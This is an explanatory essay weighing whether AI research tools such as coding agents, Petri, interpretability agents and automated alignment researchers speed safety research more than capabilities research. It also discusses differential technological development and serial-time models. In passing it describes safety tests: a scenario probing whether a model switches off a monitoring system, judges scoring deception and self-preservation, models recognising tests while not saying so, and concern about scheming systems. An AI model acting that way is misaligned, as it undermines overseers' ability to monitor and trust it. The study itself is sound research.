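# Whether AI research tools speed up AI safety research more than capabilities research

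## The tools, and what it means to speed up one field more than another

AI research tools are AI systems that do research or help people do it. They search the literature, write and run code, look inside other models and test how those models behave. People who study the risks of AI disagree about which research the tools will help most. Some expect them to help work on making AI safe more than work on making it powerful, some expect them to help both about equally, and others think work on making AI powerful will gain first. The disagreement matters because a method for keeping a powerful system under control is most useful if it exists before the system does.

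Safety research here means work to make AI systems behave as people intend and to detect when they do not. Its largest part is alignment research, which concerns what a system tries to do. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, distinguishes alignment from competence and morality, since an aligned system may be too stupid to succeed or may faithfully run a phishing campaign for a scammer. Capabilities research aims to build systems that can do more, or do the same at lower cost. It is by far the bigger field. According to Transformer, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, the first of its GPT language models. That number had grown about sixfold by 2025, but most resources still went into making AI faster, smarter and cheaper.

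### Why much work fits both labels

These definitions classify research by its aim, but a finding can easily serve an aim its author did not have. One example is hallucination, a language model's tendency to make claims that its source does not support. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) count it among ten alignment failures, along with deception and compliance with harmful requests. A company that sells a chatbot would also consider it a product defect and pay to fix it, whether or not anyone worried about safety.

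Scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer easily check, is a harder case. These methods let developers train systems on tasks that humans can't reliably judge, which improves safety but also expands what the systems can learn. Readers raised this problem in the discussion under *a note about differential technological development*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One observed that many oversight methods improve capabilities if they work well, and was confused about whether to want them. Another asked whether experimental alignment research could avoid improving capabilities even in principle. That reader then narrowed the concern, arguing that dangerous AI comes closer mainly through scaling up models and that most interpretability work does little to help with scaling.

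So the comparison between the fields depends mostly on how far a project advances each of them, and little on its label.

### The main kinds of tool

Some research tools are general-purpose, meaning that any field can use them equally. The clearest examples are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the relevant files, writes code, runs it, looks at the errors and tries again. According to Transformer, current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some human supervision. These steps are not specific to safety research.

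Literature and writing assistants are also general-purpose, even when their makers have safety in mind. Ought, a machine learning lab, built the research assistant Elicit to support reviews of empirical studies. The lab designed it around supervising the steps of reasoning instead of judging only the outcome, as is usual, and hoped such designs would avoid some alignment risks in the long run. Elicit now markets the product to the pharmaceutical industry and academia. A safety researcher who uses it to survey a literature has no advantage over a capabilities researcher who does the same.

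Special-purpose tools do a task that belongs to safety research. Some are used for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, on the reasoning that they must contain much of the information in the activation. The descriptions can still be wrong, and sometimes mention details that weren't in the text the model read, so Anthropic's researchers read them for themes and seek confirmation by other methods.

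Anthropic used this tool in safety tests, where it indicated that Claude models suspected a test more often than they mentioned one in their output. It also helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. This second use is ordinary product repair, so the overlap between the fields extends to special-purpose tools too. Outsiders can try the method on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for interpretability.

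An auditing agent probes another model for unwanted behaviour and reports what it finds. Anthropic released an open-source example, Petri, in October 2025. In Petri, an auditor model simulates situations for the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses Petri as a major part of its tests for whether models are prone to sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company.

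Of these tools, automated alignment researchers take over the most research work. They are AI agents that propose, run and evaluate alignment experiments with little human help. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on the problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that such agents are worth building because alignment has many more promising directions than people to pursue them. Each agent is a general-purpose model given a workspace and a safety problem to solve, so it belongs partly to both classes of tool, general-purpose and safety-specific.

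### Differential technological development

Interest in the relative speed of the two fields comes from an older, broader idea called differential technological development. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that the world could fully enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential. He argued that people have more power over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. He proposed using that power to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains that this was an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole.

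The order in which technologies arrive matters because a technology that many already share is hard to take back. Bostrom's main example is nanotechnology, where defences should be in place before many independent powers hold the offensive version. In biology, the same reasoning favours vaccines, sensors and diagnostics over anything that would help to make a weapon. It applies to AI with little change. A test that catches a deceptive model is very useful before companies release models that deceive well, and less useful afterwards.

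Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, cite climate policy as a working example, in which governments advance low-emission technologies ahead of the dirtier ones they replace. The approach requires people to be able to anticipate what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival. They find that both are sometimes possible and that the approach looks promising for AI.

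The first condition is the weak point. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) collects technologies that well-informed people classify in opposite ways. A missile shield seems defensive, yet many analysts held that an American shield would make an American first strike more likely by blunting the retaliation. Even Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call superintelligence protective, but also thinks it plausible that protection may eventually require it. AI research tools present a milder form of the same difficulty. Whether a better coding agent is protective depends on what people use it for, and how much.

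### The speed-up ratio

If AI research tools multiply the pace of safety research by *s* and the pace of capabilities research by *c*, the speed-up ratio is *s* divided by *c*. A ratio above 1 means that the tools speed up safety research more.

Suppose a dangerous capability is *T* years away at today's pace. With tools, it arrives in *T/c* years. During that time safety researchers work at *s* times their present pace, so before the capability arrives they do work that would take *T* × *s/c* years at today's pace.

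Not all of what safety requires goes faster with better tools. Clock-bound work takes calendar time however good the tools are. A parliament needs months or years to pass a law, and an experiment that builds on an earlier result cannot begin until that result is in. Work of this kind gets *T/c* years and no more. With *T* = 6 the figures are these:

| Case | Speed-up ratio | Capability arrives after | Tool-assisted safety work by then | Time for clock-bound work |
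|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools (*s* = 1, *c* = 1) | 1 | 6 years | 6 years' worth | 6 years |
| Safety gains more (*s* = 2, *c* = 1.5) | 1.33 | 4 years | 8 years' worth | 4 years |
| Equal gain (*s* = 2, *c* = 2) | 1 | 3 years | 6 years' worth | 3 years |
| Capabilities gains more (*s* = 1.5, *c* = 2) | 0.75 | 3 years | 4.5 years' worth | 3 years |

When both fields double their pace, safety researchers still finish the same amount of work that tools can speed up before the capability arrives. But legislators, and everyone else whose work takes a fixed amount of calendar time, have three years instead of six. Bostrom described developments that advance offence and defence equally as neutral from a security perspective, but an equal speed-up is a loss when part of the defensive work can't speed up.

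Even a ratio above 1 does not guarantee a gain. For example, with *s* = 2 and *c* = 1.5, a capability that would have arrived in six years arrives in four, and researchers can do eight years' worth of tool-assisted work by then. If making the capability safe takes seven years' worth of assisted work and three and a half years of clock-bound work, they finish only with the tools. If it takes five years of each, they would have had time for both without the tools, but now have only four years for the clock-bound work. The ratio determines how much assisted work gets done before the capability arrives, but the time for clock-bound work depends only on *c*.

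The arithmetic holds *s* and *c* constant, although the tools keep improving. Also, *c* stands for the effect on the arrival date, which can be much smaller than the speed-up for a single capabilities researcher, because capabilities research has its own bottlenecks. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes two. First, some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but do not shorten any one of them. Second, adding researchers helps only if they avoid repeating each other's work and can combine their results. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes only that such limits could delay a runaway acceleration of AI research.

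### What does not speed up

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, makes the argument about clock-bound work for society as a whole. If every process in history sped up by the same factor, the same events would happen in the same order, just on earlier dates. But human thought, conversation and learning are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. The paper compares a century of technological progress in ten years to technology advancing at its normal rate while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

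The paper also describes the Cuban missile crisis running ten times as fast, which would have left 31 hours to resolve it. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been different and much riskier. Better information would not have removed that constraint, because the participants needed time to change their minds. The paper acknowledges that very capable AI advisers might help decision-makers a good deal, so the part of governance limited by calendar time may shrink somewhat, but it still predicts that human brains and institutional schedules will set the pace.

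### Soares's toy model

Laws and negotiations are the obvious examples of work limited by calendar time. Soares argues that part of alignment research is too, and illustrates this with a toy model. In the model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. Soares thinks a more realistic scenario is 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also gives 900 person-years of useful work. The other 100 person-years divide into four pieces that take 25 years each. The four pieces can be worked on at the same time, but the steps within each must be done in order, so adding people doesn't speed them up.

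If AGI is 26 years away, the 25-year pieces finish with a year to spare. If something brings AGI forward by two years, they do not finish, even though all 900 years of parallel work are complete. An arrival after 24 years instead of 26 corresponds to a *c* of about 1.08. Any *c* above 1.04 leaves less than the 25 years required, and no value of *s* can compensate as long as the tools don't speed up the serial pieces.

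Soares wrote this to argue against researchers who defend work that advances capabilities by saying it advances alignment more. They are claiming that the ratio exceeds 1. Soares replies that such work adds parallel labour, which will be plentiful once AGI is close, but leaves less serial time, which will be scarce.

Soares's rule of thumb is that research divides well among many people when it stays close to observing how present systems behave, but not when it needs new concepts or a theory of how minds work. In the worst case, a field has to train a new generation in a half-right framework before anyone in the field can see its flaws, and Soares reads parts of the history of mathematics and physics that way. The figure of 25 years is an illustration rather than a measurement, and Soares says the real situation is more complicated.

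The model depends on the serial part being large, and several readers of the essay disputed that. One pointed out that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, and that engineering is much easier to divide among people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. Soares's side replied that alignment is not yet engineering, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. On this view, inventing the framework is the slow part, and large teams become useful once somebody has done it.

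Another reader doubted that safety needs a comprehensive theory, and suggested that a "craft" of alignment, good enough for current systems, might let people use those systems to work out the craft for the next ones. This objection is the most relevant to research tools, because it describes what the builders of automated alignment researchers hope for. The reader acknowledged that capabilities must rise gradually enough for the craft to stay ahead, or developers must hold back until it does. If capabilities jump, the craft will be out of date just when people need it, and Soares's worry will apply again.

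It is also uncertain whether work that is serial for people stays serial for AI. Soares's 25 years include both one person's long thinking and the wait for new people. Trammell notes that new copies of an AI system can start with everything the old ones know, without years of education, and that the systems may improve at judging research directions much faster than people do. That would shorten serial research, though it would not make a legislature act faster. But copies of one model share its biases, so they lack the kind of disagreement a field needs when it is stuck in a wrong framework. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr.

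According to Trammell, researchers have barely studied how far research can run in parallel. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time, and looking for the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate work. The suggested problem, training a small language model more efficiently, belongs to capabilities research. Comparing the two fields would require repeating the measurement on a safety problem, but the conceptual work that Soares has in mind is the hardest to state as a well-defined problem.

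## The case that the tools favour safety research

### Tools for thinking and writing

One reason to expect a speed-up ratio above 1 is that the two fields involve different daily work. *Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees and a researcher known as janus, describes capabilities research as empirical, with quick feedback and a lot of trial and error, and alignment research as wordier, more philosophical and often out of contact with reality. If this is right, a tool that helps people think and write should help alignment researchers more than capabilities researchers.

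Kees and janus wanted to build such tools around base models, which are language models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. Base models drift off topic, lose track of long documents and pursue no goal. Capabilities researchers treat these traits as flaws, but Kees and janus thought that fixing them would supply the missing pieces of a dangerous autonomous agent. They proposed leaving the model as it was and having a person provide the goals and memory, while the model provided variety and broad knowledge. They called this combination a cyborg. Their main example of a tool was Loom, an interface that displays a model's possible continuations of a text as a tree. The user steers throughout by reading several branches, cutting the bad ones and asking for more text from any point.

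Kees and janus also set out how the plan could go wrong. It might not work, since most of the evidence for it was anecdotal. It might also advance capabilities directly, because most ways of making a system more useful also make it more of an agent. They compared this to designing a missile, where better shape and aim improve accuracy only up to a point, after which the designer has to install a computer to steer it. Cyborg tools create a similar temptation to automate the steering, since a record of how people steer a model is useful data for doing so.

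Kees and janus worried most that capabilities researchers would adopt the tools, and called this risk the "weakest link" in the plan. They expected almost any tool to have uses in both fields. They also suspected that capabilities researchers, who had got far by trial and error with little understanding of intelligence, might gain a lot from better thinking. Developers could avoid public demonstrations, or build tools that are hard to use without training, but Kees and janus expected these barriers to work best for the least useful tools. So they presented the difference between the fields as an opportunity to look for tools that favour alignment, and did not claim to have found one.

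A later blog post, *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*, made the bolder argument that publishing the code for a program its author had built to manage notes and prompts would mostly help alignment. It reasoned that alignment work is largely reading, writing and persuading, while capabilities work is largely coding, for which good tools already existed. It also argued that clumsy interfaces hide part of what a model can do, so people discuss AI as if it were weaker than it is. Better interfaces, it claimed, would correct that impression and make it easier to win money and laws for safety.

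In the comments, the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake replied that people who learn how powerful AI is may decide to build more of it, and that one strong builder could outweigh everyone who was scared by it. Leake wanted such tools to reach alignment researchers before the general public. The draft's author answered that the gap would close eventually, and Leake replied that a delay would still give people more time. The author then partly agreed, since good tools let people experiment, and experiments can advance capabilities in unforeseen ways. People playing with early language models, for instance, found that step-by-step reasoning improved the answers, and some years later OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason that way. The author ended up unsure whether interfaces help alignment or capabilities more, and thought that publishing should require a benefit that overwhelmingly favours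 alignment.

Alignment research has moved closer to capabilities research. Most of what Anthropic's alignment science team published between January 2024 and July 2026 was experiments on models, benchmarks and software. The team describes its work as machine learning research, so its output doesn't represent more philosophical groups, but it shows that a large part of the field now needs the same coding help as capabilities research. Kees and janus mentioned the view that good alignment research should eventually resemble capabilities research. If so, the advantage of writing tools shrinks as alignment research matures. AI companies have also built the autonomous agents that Kees and janus hoped to do without, so a safety researcher who avoids them works more slowly without preventing their development.

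### Petri, step by step

A tool can also favour safety research because its output is of little use to anyone but safety researchers. Petri, Anthropic's auditing agent, is a good test of this, because a capabilities team could in principle use something from each stage of its work.

In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher begins by writing a short instruction in plain language. One example tells the auditor to pose as a hospital administrator who asks an AI system to review a patient's case. The patient's files include a memo saying that administrators shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. The AI can also switch off a monitoring system, and the researcher wants to know whether it will do that before recommending an expensive treatment that works. A capabilities team has little use for this scenario, because leaving the monitor on doesn't make a model more capable.

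An auditor model then plays out the scenario with the model under test. It writes the user's messages, invents tools for the model to call and makes up the results. If the model refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. This stage has the most obvious use outside safety, because people who train agents also need simulated users and workplaces for them to practise in. But Petri's auditor may fail to work out what a complex program would do or what a large calculation would give, and the original version could not run code to find out. Such errors would be a serious problem in training a model to program, though they hardly matter in testing whether a model will switch off a monitor.

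Next, a judge model reads the transcript, extracts the important passages and gives scores from 1 to 10. Petri comes with 36 default scoring dimensions, such as whether the tested model deceives the user or tries to preserve itself. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the most interesting ones. A company would want some of these scores to improve its product, but they don't show how to make the model more capable.

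The main reservation is that users can replace the instructions and the scoring. Anthropic's researchers did so in an experiment on whether models depend on their written reasoning. The auditor took a model's reasoning about a logic question, altered it to imply the opposite answer, handed it back and recorded whether the model's answer changed. Models ignored the altered reasoning more often on easier questions. The result is relevant to safety because people monitor models by reading their reasoning, but it would also interest a team that wanted to improve reasoning. Anthropic's later tool Bloom, released in December 2025, generates tests for whatever behavioural trait the user chooses, so it is at least as adaptable.

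The same experiment took more than an afternoon to build from scratch and about 15 minutes to rebuild with Petri a few months later. The researchers already had a working design by then, so the comparison probably overstates the gain for a new experiment. People still had to think up the scenarios, because the models of 2025 were good at producing variations on one but poor at inventing one. Anthropic advised users to write specific instructions and to check a sample of the scores by hand.

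Another difficulty in auditing that tools have not removed is that a model's good behaviour proves little if it can tell that it is being tested. Petri's simulated users were easy to spot, using the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make scenarios more realistic, and in March 2026 the company published tests of an auditor given resources from real deployments. Capabilities benchmarks mostly avoid this problem, because a model that recognises a mathematics test still has to find the right answer. As models get better at recognising tests, researchers will spend some of the time that Petri saves on disguising them.

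Anthropic listed Petri's early users as the UK AI Security Institute and participants in two safety research programmes, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows. This fits the claim that Petri mostly serves safety, although a capabilities team would have little reason to announce that it used the tool.

### An agent that explains circuits

Interpretability agents do more technical work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to explain circuits, which are sets of components inside a model that together perform one task. One such task is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the circuit for this task contains 18 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another.

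A person chooses the task and supplies the list of components. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, studies the components one at a time. It reads the results so far, writes three to five hypotheses about what the component does, and chooses experiments to test them. It can look at which words an attention head attends to, or replace the head's output with its output on a different sentence and see whether the model's answer changes. After four or five rounds on average, it settles on a description. Claude then groups the components whose descriptions match, which gives a short account of how the circuit works.

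A capabilities team would have little use for this work. It gains nothing from the choice of circuit or from an account of how an old, small model keeps track of names. Descriptions of components in a current model would be more useful, since someone who knows how a model does a task may see how to make it do the task better. Interpretability findings have sometimes reached capabilities work that way. The agent's cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision is useful in any science, but a capabilities team can get it without an interpretability tool. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) follows the same cycle in a different interpretability task. It finds features inside a model that mark a category of text, such as French or German, and then tests explanations of them.

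It is less clear how much these agents speed up interpretability. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's explanations with those of human experts on six published tasks. The agent came close but did not consistently match the experts. It also did about as well as a simpler system in which Claude explained a fixed set of results in one pass, so letting the agent design experiments did not consistently help. Claude seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses, and could guess others from superficial clues. In some disagreements, however, the evidence went against the experts. Researchers had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous word, but it attended most strongly to that word in only 42% of 150 test passages. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) tested agents on a similar task and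 found that they can produce useful explanations, but that no underlying model is best throughout.

Tools like these raise *s* and leave *c* almost unchanged, so they are the most direct support for a ratio above 1. The size of the effect depends on how much of safety research consists of auditing models and explaining their parts. If this work takes up a quarter of safety researchers' time and tools make it instant, safety research moves 1.33 times as fast. Coding agents, which both fields use, could easily have a larger effect on each.

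### Bringing useful abilities forward

The models behind the tools could also favour safety, if the abilities needed for safety research arrive before more dangerous ones. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny make this a goal for the time when AI systems can do safety research without people. They think developers short of time may have to hand over nearly all the work of making the next systems safe. They would prefer to hand it to a system only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme (hide their own aims while appearing cooperative).

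Greenblatt and Stastny want AI to become good early at problems whose answers can't be checked quickly, such as philosophy, strategy and research on concepts that people still find confusing. They doubt that commercial pressure will produce these abilities in time, because a company can train its models on tasks that are easy to check and count on the skill carrying over to the rest. Its models might then become very good at AI research and a few profitable kinds of work long before they could do the hardest safety work. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training models on tasks that require judgement but still produce a score, such as forecasting. They also suggest collecting a lot of human feedback and testing which kinds of training carry over.

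This proposal for raising the ratio rests on the worry that the ratio will otherwise be too low. But Greenblatt and Stastny also give a reason for hope even without such an effort. They expect the safety work they have in mind to benefit more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capabilities research does. AI tools increase the supply of thinking faster than the supply of chips, so safety should gain more as the tools improve. They present no measurements to support this expectation.

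Greenblatt and Stastny also see limits to the proposal. Making models more useful in general would speed up AI progress, so they mostly set that aside. Some abilities may also be unsafe at the level safety research needs. For example, if safety research requires learning from few examples as well as top human experts do, an AI with that skill could study far more material than anyone sees in a lifetime and soon surpass people in most fields. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that safety research doesn't require this skill, but they are not confident.

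In March 2025, Forethought made a broader case for speeding up AI applications that help the world handle large risks. These include automated alignment research, forecasting, fact-checking and tools for negotiating and verifying agreements. Forethought accepts that markets will build valuable applications fairly soon after they become possible, so deliberate effort might bring some forward by only weeks or months, and others by years. But when AI is improving quickly, even a few months can change the order in which abilities arrive. Forethought's proposals include collecting specialised training data, writing tests for developers to aim at, building better interfaces and having companies reserve computing power for safety research. As AI takes over more research, a company will be able to move effort between fields by reassigning chips, so the speed-up ratio will depend partly on how it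 allocates them.

Forethought's researchers suggested around 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on such applications. One reader put the figure closer to 5%, because politicians and businesses will pay for forecasting and negotiation tools anyway. Automated safety research has fewer paying customers, so this reader would concentrate the effort there. Forethought's side replied that whichever company leads the race also has an obvious interest in automated safety research, and that building an application sooner can be worthwhile even if somebody would have built it later.

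In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that safety researchers should promote one AI ability in particular, which is avoiding "slop", or output that looks right and isn't. Demski fears that a company will ask its AI how to make a much stronger AI safe, receive a convincing plan with a hidden flaw, and follow it. When Demski asked models for help with mathematics, they produced proofs that tacitly assumed what they were supposed to prove. Models have since become very good at proofs, which a computer can check. There is no such check for a plan to control a system that nobody has built yet.

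The remedy would be models that use what they know in every context where it applies, correct their mistakes instead of defending them, and recognise what they don't know. A reader who defended the idea said it could bring the abilities that help safety research forward by three days and the dangerous ones forward by one, which adds two days to the interval between them. Another reader thought it would bring both forward by the same amount, because dangerous AI needs the same sound understanding.

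Demski agreed that the work would probably speed up capabilities, but thought it too simple to weigh safety progress against capabilities progress on one scale. Demski compared the choice to giving magic shoes to a reckless teenager who is likely to run off a cliff. The shoes make the teenager faster but also improve reactions and judgement, so they may still be worth giving. This argument supports some capabilities work even at a ratio of 1, but it holds only if false confidence is a main source of danger and companies listen when their AI expresses doubt. Demski conceded that if the leading companies would go ahead regardless, it would be a bad idea to share with them almost any insight that improves capabilities.

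### Speed-ups from models too weak to be dangerous

AI may be able to speed up safety research before it has special abilities. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher writes that they used to think making safety research ten times as fast would require an AI so capable that it might take over. They still thought good ideas were the main constraint, but came to see how much time people spend getting from an idea to a result.

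The author's team was working on parameter decomposition, a method for splitting a neural network's parameters into parts that people can study. The team spent most of its time trying the current version on toy models under many combinations of settings, studying the charts, changing the settings or the training objective, and running it again. It had more than 20 possible changes to test, so the number of combinations grew quickly. The author proposed having many agents run a few rounds each while people reviewed a selection of the results and decided where to look next.

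On that basis, the author estimated that 6 to 12 months of better tooling, with no improvement in the models, would make the work three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Somewhat better models could make it ten times as fast. In an update two months later, the author said the estimate of three to five still seemed right for the earlier work, but the team had since moved from toy models to real ones. Runs now took more than three hours instead of less than one, the measurements were less clear, and more of the job was deciding what to try. The author estimated a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times for this new phase.

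The drop is easier to understand as a share of working time. Tools have to remove two-thirds of a project's working time to make it three times as fast, and four-fifths to make it five times as fast. A gain of 1.5 to 2 times means removing between a third and a half. Quick experiments on toy models can fill two-thirds or more of a researcher's week, but this project had moved past that phase within two months.

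One commenter agreed that researchers waste a huge amount of time on menial work but doubted that this work was easy to automate. The commenter expected better infrastructure to help more than handing jobs to agents. The author had assumed that agents go off track after a few rounds, but the work of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers suggests that agents are getting better at staying on track.

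Even so, the estimates are one person's judgement of one project, and they concern only *s*. Many capabilities researchers also spend their time testing settings and comparing training objectives, so the same agents would presumably raise *c*. The estimates do support the narrower claim that safety researchers can get much of the benefit before anyone builds a model capable of taking over.

### What holds alignment research back

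John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, questioned in early 2023 whether the people who build tools for the field know what slows it down. Wentworth compared them to start-up founders who want to sell equipment to biologists but have never worked in a laboratory. Even if the founders interview plenty of biologists, Wentworth argued, their chance of making something very useful is perhaps a tenth of what it would be with laboratory experience. Wentworth suspected that many people turn to tools to avoid working on the hard problems.

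In Wentworth's own work, coding an experiment took hours or days, while finding one worth running took weeks or months. If the coding takes 2 days and the thinking takes 20, a tool that does all the coding instantly makes the project only 10% faster. A generator of random ideas would not help either, because Wentworth already had plenty. A theorem prover could show that a definition failed to give the desired result, but not how close it came. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, but for research with this balance of tasks they mostly speed up the coding, which already took a small share of the time.

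Wentworth still thought tools could plausibly double the speed of the steps that limit progress, and that a five- to tenfold gain was possible on an optimistic view. Wentworth would first try tools that display what strong researchers keep in their heads, such as a running example or the most important constraints on a problem. Wentworth also advised tool builders to make some progress on alignment themselves before returning to tools.

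Jacques Thibodeau, who was building such tools and had commented on a draft of *Cyborgism*, mostly agreed. Thibodeau had spent six months on alignment research to gain experience, and thought that was too short. Thibodeau planned to continue both the research and the tool-building, so that obstacles in the research would determine which tools to build and the tools would always have at least one real user. Thibodeau was aiming for at least a tenfold gain or, failing that, a few specific breakthroughs, and had not decided when to give up if neither came.

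Another reader doubted the larger figures because past research tools offered little precedent for them. Mathematical software and search engines for papers might have made research 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but the reader could think of no product that had clearly tripled research speed. The reader suggested that anyone who claims a threefold gain should ask whether they would get more done in three hours with the tool or in nine hours without it.

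## The case that the same tools help capabilities research as much

### Early objections

Charlie Steiner's *Take 2* (2022) raised the worry that capabilities researchers would adopt tools built for alignment before Kees and janus did, though Steiner supported work on such tools. Steiner had once thought it would be quicker to work out directly what people want from AI, but came to think that fairly modest systems, such as better autocomplete, literature search and code assistants, could transform intellectual work. Steiner noted that many other people wanted the same tools, and argued that a safety group that advances them will help everyone else get them sooner, even if the group never releases its model. Steiner thought the tools would probably help engineering more than philosophy across society, so that events would move faster and people would find it harder to react.

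The same objection came up a month later on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often debated. A user had asked what people would do with an AI assistant for alignment research. One respondent wanted something closer to an extension of the brain, with more imagination and knowledge than its user, that could serve any purpose the user had. Another reader answered that if alignment researchers built this, every capabilities researcher would start using it too. Others accepted that this was a problem but thought the tool might spread slowly, because it would take practice to use well and few people had yet used GPT-3, released in 2020, to its potential. The need for practice would do much less to slow the spread of today's coding agents, since a user only has to describe the task.

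Some kinds of AI assistance might still help one field more than the other. *Prize for alignment research tasks* (2022) asked for tasks that would help alignment more than capabilities. It suggested that turning a rough proposal into code for an experiment would help both, while checking philosophical reasoning about human values might help alignment more. Demski's experience, described in *LLMs for Alignment Research*, fits that distinction. When a model wrote bad code, Demski could keep pointing out the errors until the code worked, but conversations about technical safety research produced only "garbage". Demski wanted developers to make their models, including the public ones, more useful for safety research than for capabilities research.

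A reader asked whether people planning data centres or studying training methods would also want an AI that can collaborate on complex topics. Demski replied that the main proposal was to train models on feedback from safety researchers, which would make them better at safety research in particular. Developers could decide which dangerous research a model should refuse to help with, much as they already do for other requests. But Demski conceded that better tools for collecting feedback could serve any field, and that teaching models to use proof-checking software was closer to a general advance.

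The blogger Nicholas Decker makes the most extreme version of the objection. In a passage that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, he writes that alignment research "is simply capabilities research", a matter of patching bugs. He compares it to aviation safety, where engineers fix one cause of crashes at a time without a grand theory. If alignment and capabilities research were the same activity, no tool could favour either. But the comparison doesn't show that they are the same, because inspecting engines for metal fatigue makes aircraft safer without making them faster or cheaper. *Nicholas Decker In Hell* responds with a parable in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker, who learns to behave well because they punish mistakes. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength. His record under supervision is a poor guide to what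 the copies will do. Safety research has to deal with that kind of change, which is mostly not a concern in ordinary product repair.

### Weaknesses that both fields share

Several people hope to get around the problem by improving only the abilities that safety research most needs. Greenblatt and Stastny, for example, propose developing AIs' skills of judgement sooner. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, has suggested making AIs better at strategy, so that they might recognise runaway self-improvement as too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. A project housed at Redwood Research measures how well models do conceptual reasoning and looks for ways to get more of it out of them. Conceptual reasoning deals with questions, such as those in philosophy, that have no available right answer to check against.

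A critic writing on LessWrong considers all such plans a bad bet. The critic argues that current models weigh evidence poorly, handle messy concepts badly and become unreliable when nothing shows whether an answer is right. These faults make them worse at both alignment research and building AI, so fixing them speeds up both fields. The critic grants that alignment research seems to need more philosophical breakthroughs, so some skills may help it more, but thinks reasoning when answers can't be checked is too important to both fields to be a good target.

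This shows that the improvement would raise *c*, but not that it would raise *c* as much as *s*. Suppose a fraction *f* of a field's work depends on conceptual reasoning, and better models make that part go *k* times as fast. The whole field then moves 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*k*) times as fast. If conceptual reasoning takes up 60% of safety research and 20% of capabilities research, doubling its speed gives an *s* of 1.43 and a *c* of 1.11. The speed-up ratio is about 1.29, even though both fields had the same weakness. It would be 1 only if the two shares were equal.

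Those shares are invented, and the real ones depend on whose research is counted. The conceptual share was very high in Wentworth's projects and is presumably much lower in the experiments of Anthropic's alignment team. Capabilities research also involves some conceptual work, because someone has to choose which experiments get scarce computing power. The argument from shared weaknesses is stronger against a plan to help safety research in general than against a plan to help its most philosophical parts.

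### How far a narrow skill spreads

One response is to improve a narrower skill, such as philosophy. The critic accepts that better philosophy alone would probably do little for AI development, but doubts that anyone can improve a model's philosophy without improving its other skills. A model may get better at philosophy by getting better at messy thinking of every kind. The critic's evidence is that training models on logic problems has improved their scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and that asking models to reason step by step helped with far more problems than people first tried it on.

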